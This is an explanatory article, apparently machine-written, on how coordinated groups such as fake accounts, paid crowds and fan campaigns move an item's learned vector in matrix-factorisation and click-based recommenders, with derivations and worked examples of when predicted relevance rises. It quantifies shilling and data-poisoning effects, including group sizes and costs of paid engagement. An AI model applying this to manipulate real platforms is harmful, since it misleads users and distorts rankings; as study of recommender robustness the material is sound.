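# How coordinated users shift an item's learned vector in a recommender, and when its predicted relevance rises

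## How a recommender learns item vectors, and who tries to move them

A recommender system is software that selects what a platform shows each user, such as the next film, song, video or product. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded interactions of many people. As Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) point out in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, the method needs only past behaviour and no description of the items, so the same technique works for films, groceries or news. The method also makes a film's predicted relevance to one viewer depend on what other viewers did.

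A common form of collaborative filtering gives every user and item a short list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, and scores an item for a user by comparing their vectors. When a coordinated group, meaning users who agree to interact with the same item, adds its interactions to the data, the item's vector moves. The item's scores for users outside the group can then rise, which is usually what the group wants, but they can also fall or stay the same. The outcome depends on the geometry of the vectors, which in turn depends on how the recommender learns them.

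### Filling a table

In this example, each of four people has rated most of the same four films on a scale from −2 (hated it) to 2 (loved it). Brackets mark the three cells without a rating.

| | Thriller (2, 0) | Romance (0, 2) | Romantic thriller (1, 1) | War film (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | [1] |
| Ben (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Chloe (1, 1) | 2 | [2] | 2 | 0 |
| Dev (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | [0] | 2 |

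The pair of numbers beside each person is that person's user vector, u, and the pair beside each film is its item vector, v. The value in each cell is their inner product, u·v, which is the product of the two first numbers plus the product of the two second numbers. For Dev and the romance it is 1×0 + (−1)×2 = −2, the rating Dev gave. This calculation reproduces all thirteen ratings exactly and also fills the three empty cells. For example, it predicts that Ana, who has not seen the war film, would like it moderately. In this table, any two-number vectors that reproduce the thirteen ratings give the same three predictions.

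This method, called matrix factorisation, approximates a large table by products of short vectors. Nobody labelled the numbers in these vectors, though a reader may interpret the first as a taste for suspense and the second as a taste for romance. In practice the vectors are longer (Koren and colleagues mention 20 to 100 numbers), and the meaning of the numbers is often obscure. Some can be interpreted, however. When Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix ratings, the first dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end and serious dramas with strong female leads at the other.

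Real tables do not come out so neatly. Most cells are empty, people rate inconsistently, and no set of short vectors reproduces every rating. The usual answer is to look for the vectors that miss by least, with a penalty on large ones. If each vector incurs the penalty once, the objective is

minimise Σ (r − u·v)² + λ (Σ ‖u‖² + Σ ‖v‖²).

The first sum runs over the known ratings only, where r is the rating a user gave an item and u·v is the model's score for the same user and item. The other two sums run over all users and all items, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. The constant λ is the regularisation weight, which sets how heavily long vectors are penalised. Without this penalty, an item with only two or three ratings could get an extreme vector that fits those ratings perfectly but gives wildly wrong predictions for everybody else.

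Because u and v are both unknown and multiply each other, no formula directly gives the best answer. But if the user vectors are fixed, the objective is quadratic in the item vectors and has a single minimum, which ordinary least squares finds exactly. Alternating least squares therefore solves for all the item vectors with the user vectors fixed, then for all the user vectors with the item vectors fixed. It repeats these steps, neither of which can make the objective worse, until the vectors settle.

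The war film shows one half of such a round. Ben, Chloe and Dev rated it −1, 0 and 2. With their vectors fixed and no penalty, the film's vector (a, b) should satisfy b = −1, a + b = 0 and a − b = 2, which (1, −1) does. With λ = 1, the best vector shrinks to (2/3, −3/4), and Ana's predicted score drops from 1 to 2/3. The calculation uses no other film. At this step, an item's vector is a compromise among the people who rated it, pulled towards zero by the penalty, so a new rater can shift it.

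The method is old but still used. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) uses it instead of the main alternative, stochastic gradient descent, because it parallelizes well. Gradient descent goes through the ratings one at a time and adjusts the user's and item's vectors slightly after each. Most working systems also add terms, called biases, for general tendencies. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical viewer called Joe rates 0.3 below average, so the first estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9, before any inner product is added. An item's bias acts like one more number in its vector, matched by a constant 1 in every user's vector, so the same theory covers it.

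### Clicks instead of ratings

Star ratings are explicit feedback, in which users state how much they like or dislike an item. Most platforms have far more implicit feedback, such as purchases, plays, clicks and viewing time, and with this data the empty cells are hard to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for television. A person who never watched a show may dislike it, but may also have been out that evening or never have heard of it. Even a recorded viewing is weak evidence that the person liked the show, since they could have been asleep.

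Recorded viewings are all positive cases, so Hu and colleagues sum the error over every pair of user and show, including shows the user never watched. The target is 1 if the user has watched the show at all and 0 if not. They multiply each squared error by a confidence weight of 1 + αr, where r is the number of times the user watched the show. Setting α = 40 worked well in their experiments, and it gives one complete viewing 41 times the weight of no viewing.

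This changes two things for a coordinated group. First, every user who has ignored an item now pulls its score weakly towards zero, and a large platform has a great many such users. Second, the group can no longer vote an item down. With stars it could give the lowest rating, but with clicks it can only stay away, which leaves the entry blank, or push up the item's competitors. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that demotion can work by promoting competitors, and that this is partly why research concentrates on promotion.

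### Whose scores to count

The score u·v is called predicted relevance. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on recommenders that learn from clicks, describes the system's output as a table of these scores, which the system uses to rank items for each user. A group that wants to promote a target item tries to raise that item's scores for users outside the group. The simplest summary of those scores is their mean, called the average predicted relevance.

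Because the inner product is linear, the outsiders' average predicted relevance is ū·v, where ū is the mean of their vectors. For the four people in the table, ū = (0.75, 0.25), so the war film averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is also the mean of their individual scores, 1, −1, 0 and 2. As long as the outsiders' vectors stay fixed, a campaign can change this average only by changing v.

The average has to exclude the group's own scores, because otherwise it can rise just because the group joined. Suppose six fake accounts join, all with Dev's vector, and each gives the war film a 2. The model already predicts 2 for such accounts, so the film's vector does not move (ignoring the penalty). Yet the mean over all ten accounts rises from 0.5 to 1.4, even though no real person's score has changed. Including fans who were already on the platform causes a similar distortion, because fitting their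 new ratings tends to raise their own scores.

Most research on the subject follows this rule. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) adds malicious users to the training data but defines the attacker's gain as the sum of predicted scores over the original users alone. For a single target item, that sum is ū·v multiplied by the number of original users. Later work tends to count whether the target appears in recommendation lists, which is closer to what people see, but still counts only users outside the coordinated group. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) checks the lists of genuine users whom the attacker could not observe. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans promoting a song and measures success among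 people outside the collective.

To continue a playlist, most large platforms have moved to neural networks that take the order of the songs into account. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a public version of one that the streaming service Deezer had deployed. It computes a playlist's vector from the vectors of its songs, then ranks candidate songs by their inner product with the playlist vector. The identity with ū·v therefore still holds, with playlists in place of users, but the least-squares account of where v comes from does not apply, because the system is not plain matrix factorisation.

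### Who acts on an item

Fake accounts are the classic example of coordinated manipulation. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, described producers who send a group of users, either people or programs, into a system to vouch for a product. The aim could be to promote an item ("push" it) or demote it ("nuke" it). A fake account normally also rates other items, and these filler ratings make it look like an ordinary customer.

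Paid crowds do similar work with genuine accounts, which are harder for platforms to detect. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of about $0.80 to $3 for engagement from 100 real users. It also mentions unpaid groups, such as players who "review bomb" a game on the Steam store to protest something its makers did.

Fan campaigns can be much larger. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, followed 43 organisers from twelve Chinese fan clubs for two years and describe campaigns that mobilise millions. Platforms have changed their rules in response to fans. The social network Weibo created a separate trending section for entertainment in December 2020, and the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays in 2023. These cases are evidence of how many people fans can organise, but not of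 what happens to an embedding, because trending sections and charts need not involve vectors.

Finally, activists try to promote content they believe a platform is holding back. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users about how its feed treats different social identities and how users resist it. Some deliberately engage with posts by marginalised people to "boost" them.

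The best available figure for how common this is among ordinary users comes from a small survey in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), conducted with 100 people in the United States through the online panel Prolific on 7 May 2025. Thirty-two had at some point interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people would see. Twenty had interacted with content for this reason and twenty had avoided it, including eight who had done both. Among those who interacted, 16 wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported. The reasons for avoiding content were more mixed, and the most common were harmful content (eight people) and politics (seven).

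I would not rely heavily on the exact number. Even if the panel were a random sample of platform users, which it is not, sampling error alone would give a range of about 23 to 41 per cent. The survey also asked about individual intentions. Someone who likes a stranger's fundraising video to help it spread is not yet part of a coordinated group, so the 32 are better seen as people an organiser might recruit.

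Two literatures use different terms for these actors. Security researchers usually call the practice shilling or data poisoning, and the person behind the accounts an attacker. Lam and Riedl's shills hold false opinions "intended to mislead other users". *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023), the founding paper of the literature on algorithmic collective action, calls its approach "decidedly not adversarial" because people are using data they supply themselves to pursue legitimate interests that happen to differ from the firm's. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner build the difference between fans and attackers into their rules. Each fan may make only one edit to a playlist, inserting the song, so that the playlist remains one the fan would want to hear, whereas a fraudster has little reason to care what a fake profile looks like beyond escaping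 detection.

The distinction matters for ethics and platform policy, but it is less clear than either set of terms suggests. For example, a fan who plays a song on mute all night is a real person sending a false signal. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) say in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* that their work on fans and protesters is technically closest to targeted poisoning, and De Toni and colleagues use "collective" and "adversaries" interchangeably.

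The dispute makes no difference to the mathematics. The training procedure receives rows of interactions that don't record motive, so two groups that leave identical rows move the item's vector identically. In practice, though, the rows tend to differ. A fake account starts empty, so its operator writes its entire history and has wide freedom over where its user vector ends up, whereas a fan already has years of recorded listening and a user vector learned from it.

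## How added interactions move an item's vector

How far a campaign moves an item's vector, and in which direction, depends on how the recommender computes that vector. It may average the vectors of the item's raters, adjust the item's vector in small steps, or solve a least-squares problem for it. In the simplest case, the group has m members who share the user vector x and each give the target item the rating r. Before they act, the item's vector is v, so the model predicts the score x·v for each of them.

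The calculations here hold the user vectors fixed, as alternating least squares does in half of every round. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2024) also examines the other half, which holds the item vectors fixed. In that half, new fake accounts don't change any genuine user's vector, because it depends only on the items that user rated and the ratings they gave. Fake accounts therefore affect genuine users through the item vectors. They change only the vectors of the target and any filler items, because each item's vector is calculated separately.

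To illustrate all the rules, suppose an item has four existing raters, each with the vector (1, 0), who each rated it −1 on a scale centred on zero. Three group members, each with the vector (0.6, 0.8), then rate it +2. The existing raters' vectors all have a zero in the second position, so their ratings contain no information about the second number in the item's vector.

### Averaging

The simplest rule adds up the vectors of the people who liked the item, subtracts those of the people who disliked it, and divides by the number of people. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, where they analyse a defence called adversarial training. Their "Gaussian" recommender has a single item and n users, each of whom gives it +1 or −1. The vectors of those who like the item are scattered normally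 around some central vector, and the vectors of those who dislike it are scattered around the negative of that vector. The item starts at

v = (1/n) Σ r u,

and the model predicts that a user will like the item if u·v is positive. When m identical group members join, the new vector is the weighted mean of the old vector and the group's contribution:

v̂ = (n v + m r x) / (n + m), which means v̂ − v = [m / (n + m)] (r x − v).

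The vector moves the fraction m/(n + m) of the way from v to r x. In the example, with all the ratings cut to ±1 as the model requires, the item starts at (−1, 0) and moves three-sevenths of the way to (0.6, 0.8), ending at about (−0.31, 0.34). In the general version, the fake users can have different vectors, but no entry may exceed a bound α in absolute value. Without a bound, a single fake user with a very long vector could outweigh all the other users.

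Averaging does not depend on what the model already predicts. Even if the group's predicted score is exactly r, the item's vector still moves unless it already equals r x. For example, if an item is at (1, 0) and a new user at (0.5, 0) likes it, the average moves towards (0.5, 0), so the new user's own score falls even though they gave the highest rating available. This is harmless within the model, which uses only the sign of the score, but would matter in a recommender that ranks items by score.

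Further training doesn't correct for this. Zhang and colleagues use the loss −Σ r(u·v), which keeps falling as the scores grow, so the updates to the item's vector don't shrink when the predictions become accurate. They prove that any number of training rounds, even if the user vectors also move, only multiplies the item's starting vector by a positive number. The same algebra holds with the group's accounts included, so the group affects the item's direction only through the initial average. This makes the model convenient for proofs but a poor guide to how far a real item vector moves.

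### Gradient steps

For stochastic gradient descent on squared error, Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, give the usual update, which for a group member's rating is

v ← v + η [(r − x·v) x − λ v].

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. Apart from the penalty term, the item's vector moves along x in proportion to the residual r − x·v, which is the rating minus the model's predicted score. If the model already predicted the rating exactly, the group causes no such movement.

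In the example, let the existing raters' vector for the item first settle with λ = 1. It settles at (−0.8, 0), because the penalty holds it slightly short of (−1, 0). The group's predicted score is then −0.48 and its residual is 2.48. Now take one step with η = 0.1 that uses all seven ratings at once. The pulls of the four existing raters and of the penalty cancel exactly, since that is what it means for the vector to have settled. Only the group's pull is left, and it shifts the item by

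η m (r − x·v) x = 0.1 × 3 × 2.48 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.45, 0.60).

So the first full step after an item has settled always goes along x, whoever the existing raters are. The next step does not, because the item is now at about (−0.35, 0.60). The four existing raters rated it −1, but their predicted score is now −0.35, so their ratings pull it back along (1, 0). In the second dimension, only the penalty resists the group. If η is small enough, repeated steps lead to the least-squares vector derived below.

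For clicks and plays, a common choice of loss is Bayesian personalised ranking, or BPR, from Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012). It trains on triples made up of a user, an item i that the user chose, and an item j that the user did not. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen item well above the other. Leaving out the penalty, one step changes the two item vectors by

v_i ← v_i + η g u and v_j ← v_j − η g u, where g = 1 / (1 + e^d) and d = u·v_i − u·v_j.

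The number g plays the same role as the residual. It is close to 1 when the model ranks the chosen item far below the other item, and close to 0 when the chosen item is already far ahead. Unlike a residual, g never reaches zero, so the group keeps pulling on the item's vector whatever its score.

When a group member's choice of the target comes up in training, the target moves along x. When a genuine user who has not chosen the target comes up, the algorithm may draw the target as the unchosen item, which moves it directly away from that user's vector. Suppose the target is at (−0.8, 0) and the other item in each triple is at (1, 0). For a group member, d is −1.08, so g is about 0.75. For a genuine user at (1, 0) who chose the other item, d is 1.8 and g is about 0.14. At first, then, each push from the group has about five times the weight of each push back. If the campaign raises the target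 until this genuine user scores the two items equally, the user's g rises to 0.5, so the push back gets stronger as the campaign succeeds.

It also depends on how often the algorithm draws the target as an unchosen item. *Enhanced Bayesian Personalized Ranking for Robust Hard Negative Sampling in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the standard procedure, which pairs each recorded interaction with one unchosen item picked at random. In one pass through the data, the algorithm therefore draws each item as unchosen about as many times as the average number of interactions per item. The averages for two of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used are as follows.

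| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Pushes back per pass | Pushes from a group of 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (check-ins) | 29,858 | 40,981 | 1,027,370 | about 25 | about 299 |
| MIND (news) | 141,920 | 36,214 | 20,693,122 | about 571 | about 1,419 |

The group has the advantage in both, but it is about twelve to one on Gowalla and only five to two on MIND, where the average user has four times as many interactions. (These are counts for the complete datasets, and a training set with a share of the interactions held back would have proportionally fewer pushes back.)

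*Revisiting BPR* (2024), a replication study, notes that picking unchosen items uniformly at random is not the best method for this model. The main alternative is to favour "hard" negatives, which are unchosen items that the model scores highly for the user. As a target's scores rise, this method picks it more often as an unchosen item, so the updates that push its vector back become more frequent as well as larger.

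The opposing pushes point away from the vectors of users who ignored the item, rather than against x. The item's vector therefore loses most along tastes that are widespread on the platform and keeps more of what is specific to the group.

### Solving for the vector

Least squares computes the best vector directly, without intermediate steps. In their BPR paper, Rendle and colleagues reported that BPR clearly outperformed a least-squares method for implicit feedback on two datasets. On one of them, a sample of Netflix data, BPR with vectors of 8 numbers did about as well as least squares with 128. Rendle returned to the question in 2021 with Zhang and other colleagues, and they found that a carefully tuned version of least squares was highly competitive on four benchmarks and beat every other method in at least half of the comparisons. Work on the method continues, for example in *Core-elements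 Subsampling for Alternating Least Squares* (2025).

With the user vectors fixed, the part of the objective that involves one item is Σ (r_i − u_i·v)² + λ‖v‖², where the sum runs over the item's raters. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(Σ u_i u_iᵀ + λI) v = Σ r_i u_i.

Here uuᵀ is the square matrix of all products of two entries of u, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix in brackets is the information matrix A, which measures how tightly each direction of the item's vector is constrained. If we write b for the right-hand side, the solution is v = A⁻¹b. *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2017) points out that statisticians call this calculation ridge regression.

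Each of the four existing raters at (1, 0) adds 1 to the top left entry of A, and λ = 1 adds 1 to both diagonal entries. So A is diagonal with entries 5 and 1, b is (−4, 0), and v is (−0.8, 0), as before.

The group adds m xxᵀ to A and m r x to b, so the new vector is

v̂ = (A + m xxᵀ)⁻¹ (b + m r x).

The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard result on matrix inverses, makes it possible to update the old inverse instead of computing a new one. With s = x·A⁻¹x,

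(A + m xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − [m / (1 + ms)] (A⁻¹x)(A⁻¹x)ᵀ.

Apply this to the two parts of b + m r x in turn. For b, the first term gives A⁻¹b, which is v. In the second term, (A⁻¹x)·b equals x·A⁻¹b, which is x·v. The result is

v − [m (x·v) / (1 + ms)] A⁻¹x.

For m r x, the first term gives m r A⁻¹x and the second takes away the fraction ms/(1 + ms) of it, which leaves

[m r / (1 + ms)] A⁻¹x.

Adding the two and moving v to the left gives the shift:

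**v̂ − v = [m (r − x·v) / (1 + ms)] A⁻¹x.**

In the example, A⁻¹x = (0.6/5, 0.8/1) = (0.12, 0.8), and s = 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.712. The multiplier is 3 × 2.48 / (1 + 3 × 0.712) ≈ 2.37, so the item's vector shifts by about (0.28, 1.90), from (−0.8, 0) to about (−0.52, 1.90).

The item's vector moves forwards along A⁻¹x when the residual r − x·v is positive and backwards when it is negative, so a high rating raises the group's predicted score only if it exceeds the current prediction. Inner products are unbounded, so a model can predict 5.3 for a group on a five-star scale. If the members then all give five stars, the residual is −0.3 and the group's predicted score falls. A group that wants to demote an item must rate it below the score the model predicts for them, so low ratings from users already predicted to hate the item have very little effect.

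The group's size appears both above and below the line, which limits what numbers can do. Taking the inner product of the shift with x shows what happens to the group's own score:

x·v̂ − x·v = [ms / (1 + ms)] (r − x·v).

The score moves a fraction ms/(1 + ms) of the way from the old prediction to r, so it never passes r. Each additional member moves it less than the one before.

| Members (m) | Share of the gap closed | Item vector | Group's own predicted score |
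|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | (−0.80, 0.00) | −0.48 |
| 1 | 42% | (−0.63, 1.16) | 0.55 |
| 3 | 68% | (−0.52, 1.90) | 1.21 |
| 10 | 88% | (−0.43, 2.44) | 1.69 |
| 100 | 99% | (−0.39, 2.75) | 1.97 |
| no limit | 100% | (−0.38, 2.79) | 2.00 |

The group closes half the gap when m = 1/s, which here is 1.4 members. So few are needed because no existing rater's vector had a component in the second dimension, where most of x lies. If all n existing raters had shared the group's vector and there were no penalty, s would be 1/n, and the group would need n members to close half the gap. In that case, m members would close m/(n + m) of the gap, the same fraction as under averaging.

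The path in the table is a straight line, so adding members to the group moves the item's vector further in the same direction. That direction is A⁻¹x, which generally differs from the direction of the group's own vector, x. The matrix A⁻¹ shrinks each direction according to how much information the item already has there. In the example, it divides the first number in the group's vector by 5 and leaves the second unchanged, so the item moves at 81 degrees to the first axis, while the group's vector is at 53 degrees.

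A high rating from the group can lower one of the item's numbers even when the matching number in x is positive. If the four existing raters had been at (1, 1), for example, A⁻¹x would be about (−0.02, 0.18), and the item's first number would fall although both numbers in x are positive. The group's own score would still rise, because s is positive for any nonzero x, but the scores for people outside the group might not.

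Shams and Leith's figures show the bending in less artificial data. They generated users in four clusters from the MovieLens film ratings, then added 100 fake accounts that were designed to resemble one cluster and all gave a target film five stars. In one version, the film's only genuine ratings were five from the targeted cluster. If all the raters share one vector, A⁻¹x is parallel to x, and the film's shift was nearly parallel to the cluster's vector, at an angle of about 1 degree when calculated from their figures. In another version, the genuine ratings came from the other three clusters, five from each. The angle was then about 43 degrees, and four of the ten numbers in the film's vector moved in the direction opposite to the sign of the corresponding number in the cluster's vector.

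The first version also allows a rough check on the length of the shift, which was about 1.63 times that of the cluster's vector. If λ is small, the formula implies a residual of about 2.3, which is plausible because the fake accounts gave ratings of 5 and the target films had average ratings of 3 or less.

### The constant in Shams and Leith's theorem

In Theorem 1, Shams and Leith derive the same shift in a different form, m × K × A⁻¹x, where K = (I + XᵀA⁻¹X)⁻¹(y − Xᵀv). The columns of X are the fake accounts' vectors, and y contains those accounts' ratings. As printed, K is a column of m numbers, so the product is undefined, but they call K a positive constant in the text around the theorem.

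Their appendix closes most of the gap. Because all the columns of X are the same, every entry of XᵀA⁻¹X equals s, and a series of lemmas shows that all m entries of K are then equal. The constant is that common value, which works out as

K = (r − x·v) / (1 + ms).

With this value the theorem and the formula above agree. However, K is constant only across the members of a given group. It shrinks as m grows, so the shift is not proportional to the number of fake accounts, as "m × K" might suggest. K is positive in their set-up because the fake accounts give the maximum rating of 5 and the model predicts less than that. It is normally negative for a demotion campaign that gives the lowest rating. Their case-by-case analysis of which numbers in the item's vector rise and which fall assumes a positive K, so every direction in it has to be reversed for demotion.

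The proof also contains a more general result, which covers groups whose members have different vectors and give different ratings:

v̂ − v = A⁻¹X (I + XᵀA⁻¹X)⁻¹ (y − Xᵀv).

This version fits fans, who bring their own listening histories. The shift is still a weighted sum of the members' individual directions A⁻¹x_k, but each member's weight now depends on who else takes part. The entry of XᵀA⁻¹X for two members measures how much their contributions overlap. If it is zero for every pair, the total shift is the sum of the shifts each member would have caused alone. Identical members overlap completely, which is why their effect levels off so quickly in the table. A varied group can move an item further in total, although its members may move it in different directions.

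### A penalty that grows with the item

The formula assumes that λ stays the same when the group arrives, which is not true of every recommender. Stochastic gradient descent applies the penalty each time it processes a rating. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues show that this gives an item with n ratings a total penalty weight of λn. They add the same scaling to least squares, with an exponent that adjusts the penalty from constant to fully proportional to n.

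Under the proportional version, every group member who pulls the item towards r also adds to the pull towards zero:

v̂ − v = m (A + m xxᵀ + mλI)⁻¹ [(r − x·v) x − λv].

Suppose λ = 0.25, so the four existing raters in the example produce the same total penalty of 1 as before. The group raises the total to 1.75, and the item moves to about (−0.36, 1.45) instead of (−0.52, 1.90). A group with no residual now also has an effect, because its ratings shrink the item's vector even when the model already predicts them exactly.

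### When missing entries count

For clicks and plays, Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *iALS++*, give every pair of user and item a target of 0 with a small weight α₀, and add a target of 1 with full weight for each recorded interaction. By the same steps as before, the matrix and the right-hand side for one item become

A = Σ uuᵀ (over users who chose the item) + α₀ Σ uuᵀ (over all users) + λI, and b = Σ u (over users who chose it).

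If the group consists of people already on the platform, their missing entries are in A from the start, and the shift is the same as before with r = 1:

v̂ − v = [m (1 − x·v) / (1 + ms)] A⁻¹x.

New accounts add their own weak zeros along with their clicks, so their score approaches 1/(1 + α₀) instead of 1. With α₀ = 0.1, the limit is 0.91, a minor difference. If repeated plays give interactions extra weight, as in Hu and colleagues' method, m members whose interactions each have weight w have the same effect as mw members with ordinary weight, and the effect still levels off in the same way.

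The missing entries make a much bigger difference to A. In the small example, suppose 50 more users at (0, 1) never interacted with the item, and each missing entry counts as a zero with weight 0.1. Together they add 5 to the second diagonal entry of A, as much as five actual raters would. The item had been free to move in the second dimension, but it is now held more firmly there than in the first. It starts at the same point, (−0.8, 0), but s falls from 0.712 to about 0.18, and the group needs 5.6 members instead of 1.4 to close half the gap.

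The settings that Rendle, Zhang and colleagues used suggest how strong this effect is at a realistic scale. For the MovieLens 20M dataset, they had 136,677 users and α₀ = 0.1, so an item's missing entries together count as much as about 13,700 people who chose it. The average film has about 500 interactions. For the Million Song Dataset, with 571,355 users and α₀ = 0.02, the missing entries count as much as about 11,400 people, while the average song has some 800 interactions. For a typical item, then, A mostly reflects the tastes of everyone on the platform, and only to a small extent those of the people who chose it. A therefore bends the shift in much the same way for one ordinary item as for another.

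These figures also set a minimum group size. The average of s over all users is at most d/(α₀N), where d is the length of the vectors and N is the number of users. (If G is the sum of uuᵀ over all users, the values of u·G⁻¹u add up to d, and the other terms in A can only make s smaller.) On MovieLens 20M, with vectors of 128 numbers, this limit is about 0.0094, so a group with an average s would need at least 107 members to close half the gap between its own predicted score and 1. A group with unusual tastes has a larger s, because the users who ignored the item add little to A in the group's direction, and so it needs fewer members.

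## When average predicted relevance rises, and for whom

When an item's vector moves from v to v̂, its score for a user with vector u changes by u·(v̂ − v). With the least-squares shift, this is

change for one user = [m (r − x·v) / (1 + ms)] u·A⁻¹x.

Taking the mean over all outsiders replaces u with their mean vector ū:

**change in the average = [m (r − x·v) / (1 + ms)] ū·A⁻¹x.**

Since m and 1 + ms are both positive, they affect only the size of the change. The average predicted relevance rises exactly when the residual r − x·v and the alignment ū·A⁻¹x have the same sign. It falls when they have opposite signs and does not change when either is zero.

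A group can choose the sign of its residual by rating the item above or below the model's predicted score. The alignment is harder to control because it also depends on the outsiders, through ū, and on the item's existing raters, through A. If the alignment is negative, rating the item above its predicted score lowers its average predicted relevance, and rating it below that score raises the average. Recruiting more members with the same tastes only makes the unwanted change larger.

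### Gains and losses by type of user

In the running example, four existing raters at (1, 0) rated the item −1, and three group members at (0.6, 0.8) then rated it +2. The item's vector shifted by (0.28, 1.90). Its scores for different outsiders change as follows.

| Outsider's vector | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.80 | −0.52 | +0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.90 | +1.90 |
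| (0, −1) | 0.00 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| (1, −1) | −0.80 | −2.41 | −1.61 |

If half the outsiders are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), the average rises by 1.09. If those at (0, 1) are at (0, −1) instead, the average falls by 0.81, even though the group, its ratings and the item's new vector are the same. With ten group members instead of three, this second population's average would fall by 1.04. If the three members had rated the item −2, as in a small review bombing, their residual would be −1.52 and the second population's average would rise by 0.49.

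The item's predicted relevance rises for a user at (a, b) when 0.12a + 0.8b is positive, which is above the line b = −0.15a, and falls for users below that line. The group's own vector has a large first number, but that number has little effect here because the four existing raters already strongly constrain the item's vector in that dimension.

When the group's residual is positive, the item's predicted relevance always rises for the group. A user at x has alignment x·A⁻¹x, or s, which is positive for any nonzero x because A is a sum of squares plus a positive penalty. A user who differs from the group by a small vector e has alignment s + e·A⁻¹x, which stays positive if e is short enough. In the example, predicted relevance rises for everyone within a distance of 0.88 of the group.

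This holds even if some of the item's numbers move against the targeted cluster's signs, because the score depends on the total over all dimensions. In Shams and Leith's MovieLens data, the four numbers that did so lowered the film's score in that cluster by only about 0.13 stars, while the other six raised it by about 2.79.

### One step, a full fit and a plain average

Other training rules lead to different conditions. For one gradient step on an item that has already settled, the shift is η m (r − x·v) x, so average predicted relevance rises when the residual r − x·v and ū·x have the same sign.

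Let c be the mean of the group members' contributions r_k x_k, which is r x if the members are identical. Averaging moves the item's vector part of the way from v to c, so average predicted relevance rises when ū·c is greater than ū·v.

The rules can give results with opposite signs for the same campaign. Suppose half the outsiders are at (1, 0) and half at (1, −1), so their average is ū = (1, −0.5). Then ū·x is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but ū·A⁻¹x is 0.12 − 0.4 = −0.28.

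| Training rule | Average rises when | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging (ratings cut to ±1) | ū·c > ū·v | +0.51 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.1 | r − x·v and ū·x have the same sign | +0.15 |
| Full least squares | r − x·v and ū·A⁻¹x have the same sign | −0.66 |

The group and the average outsider are alike only in the first dimension, where both have positive numbers. The first gradient step moves the item in both dimensions, and the outsiders' average predicted relevance rises because of the movement in the first. As training continues, the existing raters pull the item's first number back while its second keeps growing, which lowers the average. It starts at −0.80, rises to −0.65 after one step, then falls to −0.74 and −0.88 before settling at −1.46. Because the average is still above its starting value after one or two steps, someone who checked then would conclude that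 the campaign had worked.

Click-based models trained in small steps have the same first-step condition, but no residual that can turn negative. Under BPR, the group's pull on the item always points along x. The same is true of models that use a softmax, which converts the scores of all items into probabilities of being the user's next choice. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (Cheng, 2026) gives the update for such a model. When a user chooses an item the model gave probability q, the item's vector moves by η(1 − q) times the user's vector. Since q is below 1, this always pulls the item towards the user, so each such choice by a group member raises the outsiders' average if ū·x is positive and lowers it if ū·x is negative. Each time a user chooses something else, the item's vector moves away from that user by ηq times the user's vector, so these models also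 develop a counter-pull as training goes on.

Under the averaging rule of Zhang and colleagues, sincere praise can lower a well-liked item's score for both outsiders and the fans who praise it. If the item and the average outsider are both at (1, 0), the item's average score among outsiders is 1. New fans at (0.6, 0.8) who rate the item +1 contribute only ū·c = 0.6, so that average falls.

### What the condition assumes

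The first assumption behind the least-squares condition is that the outsiders' vectors stay fixed. If the platform also refits them, their mean changes by Δū, and average predicted relevance changes by an extra Δū·v̂, which can be positive or negative. Shams and Leith expect this term to be small because the target is only one of the many items a user has rated, and they found the same spread between clusters when they refitted both sets of vectors.

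The second premise is that scores are inner products. If the platform instead passes the inner products through an increasing function, for example by cutting them off at the ends of a rating scale, no user's score reverses the direction of its change, but the average can. On a scale that stops at −2, a user whose inner product falls from −2 to −4 shows no loss, so small gains for other users can raise the average. If a neural network replaces the inner product, the mean vector no longer determines the average. Shams and Leith fed the MovieLens user and item vectors into a network with two hidden layers, and the campaign's effect still spread to all the clusters. This suggests that the general tendency holds without inner products, but it does not test the sign condition.

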